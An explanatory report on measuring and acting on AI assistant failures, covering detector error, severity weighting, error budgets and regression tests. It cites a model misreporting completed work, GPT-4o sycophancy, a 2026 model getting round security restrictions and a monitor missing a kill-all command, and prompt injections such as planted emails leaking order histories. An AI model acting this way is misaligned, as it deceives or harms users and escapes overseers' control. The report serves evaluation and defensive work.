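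The rows are not successive stages of the same cases. A user who isn't vulnerable can still receive a fabricated answer, and the researchers looked for outcomes in both moderate and severe cases. Whether a case is rated severe for value judgements or actions depends mainly on how much the user delegates to Claude, so adding those rates to the rate for distorted beliefs would combine users' behaviour with Claude's.

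The outcomes were sometimes serious. Some users sent confrontational messages or ended relationships after Claude had supported a conspiracy theory. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues think the outcome rates are probably minimums, because many users never return to report what happened or don't realise that anything went wrong. This is a good argument that cases were missed, but false positives could still make the measured rates too high.

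The published intervals are narrow because they reflect only the size of the sample. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so rating a moderate conversation as severe counted as close agreement. The researchers summarised 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the full sample, were rated severe. If the 7,200 includes all such cases, about 6,000 were rated moderate, and wrongly rating a tenth of that number as severe would account for about half of the severe total. The first filter, by contrast, lowers the count, because it missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations.

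About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with roughly 5% on healthcare and wellness and under 1% on software development. Software development accounted for about 40% of usage, so the overall rate would rise if programmers left and nothing else changed.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common in this set, particularly after May 2025. They don't know why, but different kinds of people may have begun to leave feedback. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a team that measured quality by approval could make this problem worse while its approval ratings rose.

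### Applying chatbot rates to other applications

The published rates cover little of what other companies build on these models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, traffic from developers' applications, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Sharma and colleagues studied only the consumer version of Claude.

If the support assistant's team applied GPT-5.4's rate for misrepresenting whether work was complete, 259 per 100,000 replies, it would predict about 13,000 such replies a month at five replies per conversation. The assistant's actual rate per reply could easily be higher, because customers regularly ask it to cancel orders and send emails, while many ChatGPT conversations involve no task to complete. It could also be lower, because the team can check each claim against the order database.

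Annotators in the food-ordering study found defects in 20% of the test conversations they read, which is a reason not to assume that a well-rated model will produce an application with few errors. But the study counted kinds of defect that the chatbot studies didn't set out to measure, and its 20% is no better as a forecast for the support assistant.

### The problem of self-reported figures

The company that runs each chatbot chose what to count, usually used its own model to count it, and decided what to publish. The studies differ in how much they disclose.

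| Source | Unit | Detector | Human check | Published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly user and message | OpenAI's own system | Clinicians rated test replies | Warning that estimates may change |
| Williams and colleagues | Assistant reply | GPT-5 Thinking | Graders validated for earlier system cards | Standard errors for sampling |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 coding tests | Last turn of a simulated task | Language-model monitor | 84 labelled transcripts | Sensitivity on those transcripts |
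| Sharma and colleagues | Conversation | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ratings compared with human labels | 95% intervals for sampling |

A grader from the same family as the model it grades may make the same errors and so fail to catch them. For instance, if both learned the same false claim, the grader could approve a reply that contains it. An outsider can't check for this without the logs.

Operators give privacy as their main reason for not releasing their logs. Sharma and colleagues published summaries of groups of conversations without raw user data, and privacy restrictions limited them to studying one conversation at a time. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information before their analysis and released only totals and statistical comparisons. Privacy is a strong reason not to publish conversations about suicide or a failing marriage, but a much weaker reason to withhold a detector's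 sensitivity and specificity, which reveal nothing about any one user and would let outsiders correct the reported rates for the detector's errors.

Self-reported figures can be honest. Williams and colleagues disclosed that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, an error that had made their forecasting method look better. They also reported that, on their main test, the method did no better than assuming rates would stay the same. But they had the data, and a reader of the original figure could not have found the mistake.

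Some outside checks are possible. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts, so other researchers can try them on conversations they are allowed to read. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the production results, which made it harder to adjust them afterwards. They predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

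Williams and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't require private logs. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations, graded the results, and compared the rates with those in production. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outsider could use this method to question a published rate that was wrong by a factor of ten, but probably not one that was wrong by a factor of two.

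The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI reports that the model acted outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. These results measure the model's behaviour in difficult situations, but not how often real users create such situations, so they can't confirm the rates OpenAI measured in its own traffic.

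## Using the measurements in development decisions

Each month, the support assistant's team knows roughly how many attacks succeeded and how much harm each did, and must use these numbers to decide what to fix and whether to release the next version. The simplest way to combine them is to give each severity level a weight, multiply each weight by the number of attacks at that level, and add the results. If 45 of the month's 50 successful attacks were trivial, 4 moderate and 1 severe, the total would be 45 times the trivial weight, plus 4 times the moderate weight, plus the severe weight.

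| Severity | Successes | Weight | Points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 45 | 1 | 45 | 0.4% |
| Moderate | 4 | 100 | 400 | 3.8% |
| Severe | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 95.7% |
| Total | 50 | | 10,445 | |

The single severe case supplies 96% of the total, so the total mostly reflects whether a severe attack happened. If severe attacks arrive independently at an average of one a month, 37% of months will have none and 26% will have two or more. In a month with none, the total would drop to 445, and the team could report a 96% improvement that was due to chance. Trivial attacks could increase tenfold and add only 4% to the total. None of the 50 events scored close to the average of 209 points per success.

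With a narrower range of weights, many trivial cases can instead outweigh a severe one. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes 3 points for a critical failure, 2 for a high one, 1 for a medium one and 0.5 for a low one. If the team classes its severe case as critical, its moderate cases as medium and its trivial cases as low, the total is 29.5 points. The severe case accounts for 10% of that total and the trivial cases for 76%, so the quickest way to improve the score would be to work on attacks that did no harm.

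Bajaj also sets a limit for each kind of application. The limit for customer-facing applications is 5 points per 1,000 requests. If each conversation counts as one request, the support assistant could have 1,666 critical failures a month and stay within the limit. Any such score is worth recalculating, because Bajaj's worked example has a credit-decision system at 50% of its limit when the formula gives 5%.

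### Separate rates, hard limits and error budgets

Publishing a separate count for each severity level removes the need for severity weights. The intervals below account for chance variation, but they assume that attacks are independent and that the team found them all.

| Severity | Successes per million conversations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 45 | 33 to 60 |
| Moderate | 4 | 1 to 10 |
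| Severe | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |

Trivial events are common enough for their count to show a trend, but severe events are too rare. After a month with one severe attack, the team would need to see at least eight in the next month to be confident that they had become more common. The team shouldn't wait for that many, so a hard limit suits severe events better than a trend. For example, any confirmed severe event could require the team to restrict the tool involved until it has found the cause. If severe attacks average one a month, this rule will apply in 63% of months, so a month in which it doesn't apply is weak evidence that the assistant has become safer.

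An error budget is the number of failures a team agrees to allow before it stops releases. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a template from Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, the budget is the other 0.1%, or 1,000 failures for a service that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks. When a service exceeds its budget, the team halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service meets its target again. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a review that includes at least one top-priority action to address the root cause.

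A single budget of 1,000 failures for the support assistant would allow all 1,000 to be leaked order histories. The team could instead set a separate limit for each severity level, allowing 100 trivial successful attacks, 10 moderate ones and no severe ones per million conversations. The month's attacks would then use 45% of the trivial budget and 40% of the moderate one, and the one severe case would exceed the limit of zero.

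Stopping releases is less effective against attacks than against ordinary faults. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes, so fewer changes should mean fewer outages, but an attacker can find a new wording that works even when the assistant hasn't changed. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep building features during a release freeze, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows.

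*The CASE Framework* (2026) also proposes adjusting an agent's freedom to act. Its budget covers an agent's decisions, including invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns. As the budget runs down, the operator sends more decisions to people for review. This would reduce the support assistant's exposure immediately, whereas a freeze leaves the faulty version running. If the assistant sends email in 20,000 conversations a month and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each message, full review would take about 167 hours a month.

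Any failure budget depends on the team finding its failures. If its detector never flags anything, the team will never use up the budget, so it should count audited estimates of failures, rather than flags, against the budget.

### From alert to fix

Suppose the guardrail in the parcel conversation had let the assistant email the order history to the attacker, and a judge that looks for unrequested emails later flagged the conversation.

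In triage, an engineer confirms that the flag is correct, limits the damage and decides how urgent the case is. For an attack, the engineer blocks the attacker's address before looking for the cause, then searches the stored traces for that address to find out how many other customers the attacker reached. The engineer sets the priority of a group of cases by the worst one in it, so one leaked order history can come before 200 complaints about tone.

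Many findings don't start with an alert. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses 22 incidents from eight weeks of running one LLM agent system. People found about 70% of them by looking at what users see, while automated tests of individual components found almost none. The incidents went undiscovered for 13 hours to 60 days. Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj checked, 19 had triggered no alert, though court cases and press reports over-represent failures that went unnoticed until they did harm. Both collections are small, but they are a good reason to triage customers' tickets and colleagues' doubts the same way as detector flags.

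The next step is to reproduce the failure, which can be difficult. According to *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports about LLM agents, a failure may depend on a long context, the state of the agent's workspace and a particular sequence of model behaviour. The engineer should therefore replay the whole trace many times with simulated tools. If the planted email works 12.5% of the time, a single replay will probably look normal, and the engineer needs 23 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

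With a failure rate from the replays, the engineer can look for the root cause by changing one part at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Replay with reworded system instructions | Tell the model to treat emails as information only |
| Model | Replay with the previous model version | Return to that version, or retrain |
| Tool permission | Call the email tool directly with an unknown address | Reject addresses that aren't on the customer's account |
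| Detector | Run the guardrail alone on the saved tool call | Retrain it, or lower its threshold |

Several of these often contribute. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer in nearly every incident. In the parcel case, the planted line was the trigger. The assistant's permission to write to any address amplified it into a leak, and a polite answer about Thursday's delivery concealed the leak from the customer. Restricting the tool permission is the most dependable fix because it works whatever the model generates. But it would stop a customer from having a receipt sent to an accountant, so the team might let customers confirm a new address themselves.

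The engineer then saves the case as a regression test, which the team reruns before each release to check that the fault hasn't returned. The test should check a fact, such as whether an email went to an unapproved address. If it uses the judge's verdict instead, a new version could pass despite failing in a way the judge doesn't detect. The test should also include a similar but harmless request, such as a customer who really does want a receipt forwarded, so that the assistant can't pass by refusing to send anything. An attack that works one time in eight will usually fail on a single replay, so one pass is weak evidence of a fix. Even after 100 replays in which the attack never succeeds, its true success rate could be as high as 3%.

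A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users and then to more. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) combines test scores, production monitoring and limits on cost and policy violations in automatic checks before release, and mentions a companion study in which each version is promoted, held or rolled back. With the new version released to 1% of users, the support team would have 10,000 conversations a month to measure. This is enough to notice if the share containing an error doubled from 1% to 2%, since the count would rise from about 100 to 200. It is far too few to measure successful attacks, because the old version would average only half a success in that many conversations. Evidence about rare attacks before full release therefore has to come mostly from replays.

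The last step is to check in production, because tests and real use differ. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) evaluated eight runs in which AI agents built systems to turn a company's questions into database queries. Only two runs missed the accuracy target on the development benchmark, but four exceeded the limit on invalid queries in production. The benchmark and the production workload differed in database structure, query-language dialect and question style. Tests for a customer-support assistant differ from real use in similar ways, since test writers tend to phrase requests more clearly than customers do.

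### What a regression set leaves out

If the team adds only the cases its detector caught, the regression set will under-represent the kinds of error the detector usually misses. Suppose 80 of a month's 100 errors are wrong totals and 20 are missing confirmations. The detector catches 90% of the wrong totals and 10% of the missing confirmations, so the set contains 72 wrong totals and 2 missing confirmations. A new version fixes half the wrong totals but triples the number of missing confirmations. Almost half the cases in the regression set now pass, but production still has 100 errors (40 wrong totals and 60 missing confirmations).

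The food-ordering company had a set like this. Zhang and colleagues report that its entries came from the judge's failed scores, and that a case became a permanent test once it recurred. The list had 74 entries, which grouped failures by scenario and category. Of these, 43 were under "brand voice", 28 under "intent" and 3 under "personalization". No entry could be under order tracking or safeguards, because the judge had no such categories. Such a list can still catch a known fault when it returns, so Zhang and colleagues recommend treating automated judging as a "regression floor" and human review as the main evidence of quality.

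The support team can add cases to the regression set from the random audit of unflagged traffic, from tickets and refunds, and from outside researchers. It should record the source of each case and report a separate pass rate for each source. If a version passes 95% of the cases found by the detector but only 70% of those found by the audit, the lower figure is probably a better guide to undetected errors. Even with these additions, the set contains only past failures, so its pass rate doesn't estimate how often new ones occur.

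### Whether the fix worked

Suppose the team changes the system instructions to resist planted emails. Over the next month, attempts rise from 1,000 to 3,000 and successes from 50 to 90. The success rate falls from 5% to 3%, but harmful cases rise from 5 to 9 if a tenth of successes still do harm.

The lower success rate doesn't establish that the new instructions helped. The attempts might break down like this.

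| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planted emails | 400 | 720 |
| Successes from planted emails | 50 (12.5%) | 90 (12.5%) |
| Typed attempts | 600 | 2,280 |
| Successes from typed attempts | 0 | 0 |
| Overall success rate | 5% | 3% |

Planted emails work at the same rate as before. The overall rate fell only because the number of typed attempts, which never work, grew faster than the number of planted emails. The team can see this by separating the attempts by type, but it won't always know which types to separate, and attackers can also change their methods within a type.

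A comparison group deals with both problems. The team gives the new version to a randomly chosen half of its accounts and keeps the old version for the rest, so both versions face the same attackers in the same month. Assigning whole accounts is better than assigning individual conversations, which would let an attacker start new conversations until one reached the weaker version. If the old version had 45 successful attacks and the new one had 27, the difference of 18 would barely exceed the 95% margin of about 17. But a single mass mailing could produce a gap that size by chance, since its emails don't succeed or fail independently.

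It would be wrong to use this design when the old version is known to leak customers' data, because half the customers would stay exposed just so the team could get a cleaner estimate. The team can instead release the fix to everyone and replay the month's real emails through the old version, with simulated tools that can't send anything. Both versions then process the same emails, though the replay can't capture anything attackers would have done differently against the old version.

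### Silent trials and the cost of false blocks

A team can test a new guardrail by running it alongside the old one on the same traffic. The new guardrail records what it would have blocked, but only the old one can block anything. As with any detector update, reviewers audit the cases where the two disagree, along with some that neither flagged.

Anthropic used this method for a guardrail against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the new guardrail flagged 0.05% of production traffic during a silent trial. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. At those rates, the new guardrail would intervene about 500 times in a million conversations, and the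 earlier version about 3,800 times.

The 0.38% represents only about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%, and a flag rate isn't quite the same measure as an increase in refusals. The difference is still too large to be mainly due to chance. But a guardrail can also lower its flag rate by missing more attacks, so Cunningham and colleagues had people spend more than 1,700 hours in total trying to defeat the new system. None found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

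A team should measure false blocks as well as attacks. Suppose a silent trial suggests that a new guardrail would have stopped 40 of the 50 successful attacks on the support assistant, but would also have blocked 500 legitimate emails. If each point in the severity-weighted total represents one dollar of harm and the guardrail stops 80% of attacks at every severity level, it saves $8,356 a month and is worth having if a false block costs less than about $17 in staff time and lost business. Without the severe case, the saving drops to $356, and the guardrail is worth having only if a false block costs less than 71 cents. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the guardrail would stop the next severe attack, which a trial containing only one such attack can't establish.

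Because a guardrail blocks nothing during a silent trial, the trial can't show how attackers and customers will react to it. Once it goes live, attackers may adapt and customers may rephrase refused requests. This may change both the share of attacks caught and the number of false blocks, so the team should audit the guardrail again a few weeks later.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

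On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update produced a sycophantic model, which flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually candid about the measurements that informed the release.

Scores on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare results between groups of users given different versions, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

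The A/B tests didn't prevent the mistake because they measured approval, and people can approve of flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training as a reward signal. In an early assessment, it said it believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after releasing the GPT‑4o update. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a staged release with a test for sycophancy could have kept the faulty update from reaching many of them. OpenAI published no rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, so nobody outside the company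 can tell how common the problem was or how completely the rollback solved it.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is proxy measurements or testers' impressions.

### Retraining on attacks

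In December 2025, OpenAI retrained the agent in its Atlas browser after internal tests revealed a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to invent attacks. This model could try a draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent, see a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before making a final attempt. In one attack, a planted email led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

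OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks that still worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. Its engineers also used records of the attacks to improve the monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. This was sensible, because retraining alone would not have improved those defences. But OpenAI gave no attack success rate from before or after the change, and the only evidence that the new agent is more resistant is the company's own description.

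Cunningham and colleagues give numbers for a similar change. Testers had found attacks that got past Anthropic's earlier guardrail, which judged the user's messages and the model's replies separately, so the researchers replaced it with a classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation before it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the earlier design and 2 in 226,000 against the replacement, so the rate roughly halved. With counts this small, if the two guardrails were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the replacement would still occur about a quarter of the time. The figures are encouraging but don't establish how much of the improvement is real.

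### A pause and a restriction in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access and monitored the model's actions. The model sometimes found ways around security restrictions where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI paused access because its tests before release had not revealed this behaviour.

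OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. To test the monitor, staff replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and kept tuning the monitor to reduce needless interruptions, a form of false block.

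One of those low-severity misses was a command to stop every program that the model had permission to stop in its computing environment. The command did no damage because it timed out, so it might have ranked higher on a scale of potential harm. OpenAI also gave no counts, and a replay set built from known incidents has the same gap as any regression set. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but the company relied on the same monitoring to detect any circumvention.

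Outsiders provided the measurements when X restricted Grok, xAI's chatbot, in January 2026. Users had been asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children.

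The group found 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000 (65%), according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a sample that large, chance accounts for less than a percentage point either way, so the gap between 41% and 65% must come from the definitions and methods. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. These were about 0.5% of all the images, so a single "harmful image rate" would have hidden the worst category.

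X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January and later stopped Grok's public account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app or website. The detailed estimates appeared after both restrictions, so public complaints and government investigations are more likely than these figures to have prompted the changes.

Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the chatbot produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Chance could explain the fall from 82% to 67%, and xAI did not say whether it had changed anything between the tests. Meanwhile, the public account had stopped producing such images in large numbers, so anyone who measured only that account would have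 concluded that the restriction had worked.

### When the metric becomes the target

Critics of targets argue that once a team has to improve a number, it learns to improve the number without improving the product, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. The support assistant's team, for example, could halve the reported rate of successful attacks by raising the detector's threshold, reclassifying moderate cases as trivial, or making the assistant refuse so many requests that it is hardly useful. This can happen without dishonesty, because a manager under pressure will naturally look harder at the cases that seem wrongly counted against the team.

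The same thing can happen during training. The sycophantic GPT-4o is probably the clearest example, since user approval served as both a training signal and evidence for the release. Bajaj describes a related finding about reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. After a certain amount of training, the reward scores kept rising while people's ratings of the answers fell. In another system that Bajaj cites, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

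These are strong reasons to distrust a single number, but they don't justify making decisions without any numbers. OpenAI's testers had only an impression that something was off, and the company overruled them partly because nobody had measured what worried them. With a sycophancy score, they might well have persuaded the company.

Developers have tried several remedies. OpenAI now lets testers' impressions block a release. In an error budget policy, Thurgood states that the budget isn't a punishment for missing a target, which reduces the incentive to hide failures. The policy also requires the team to work on reliability if miscategorised errors hid a missed target, and it sends disputes about the calculation to the company's chief technology officer. None of these sources measures how well its remedy works, so the remedies are reasonable precautions but unproven.

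For the support assistant, it would help to report each rate next to the one a team could make worse in order to improve it. The rate of successful attacks should appear next to the rate of false blocks, and the error rate next to the share of requests the assistant completes. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the target should draw and label the audit sample, and the team shouldn't train on the audited cases until it has replaced them in the sample with new ones.

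A team can unintentionally overestimate its best version by trying many versions against the same test. Suppose it writes 20 sets of system instructions, each of which would pass 90% of cases in the long run, and scores them on 200 test cases. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 94% through luck alone. Scoring the winner again on fresh cases removes this advantage and requires only 200 more cases.
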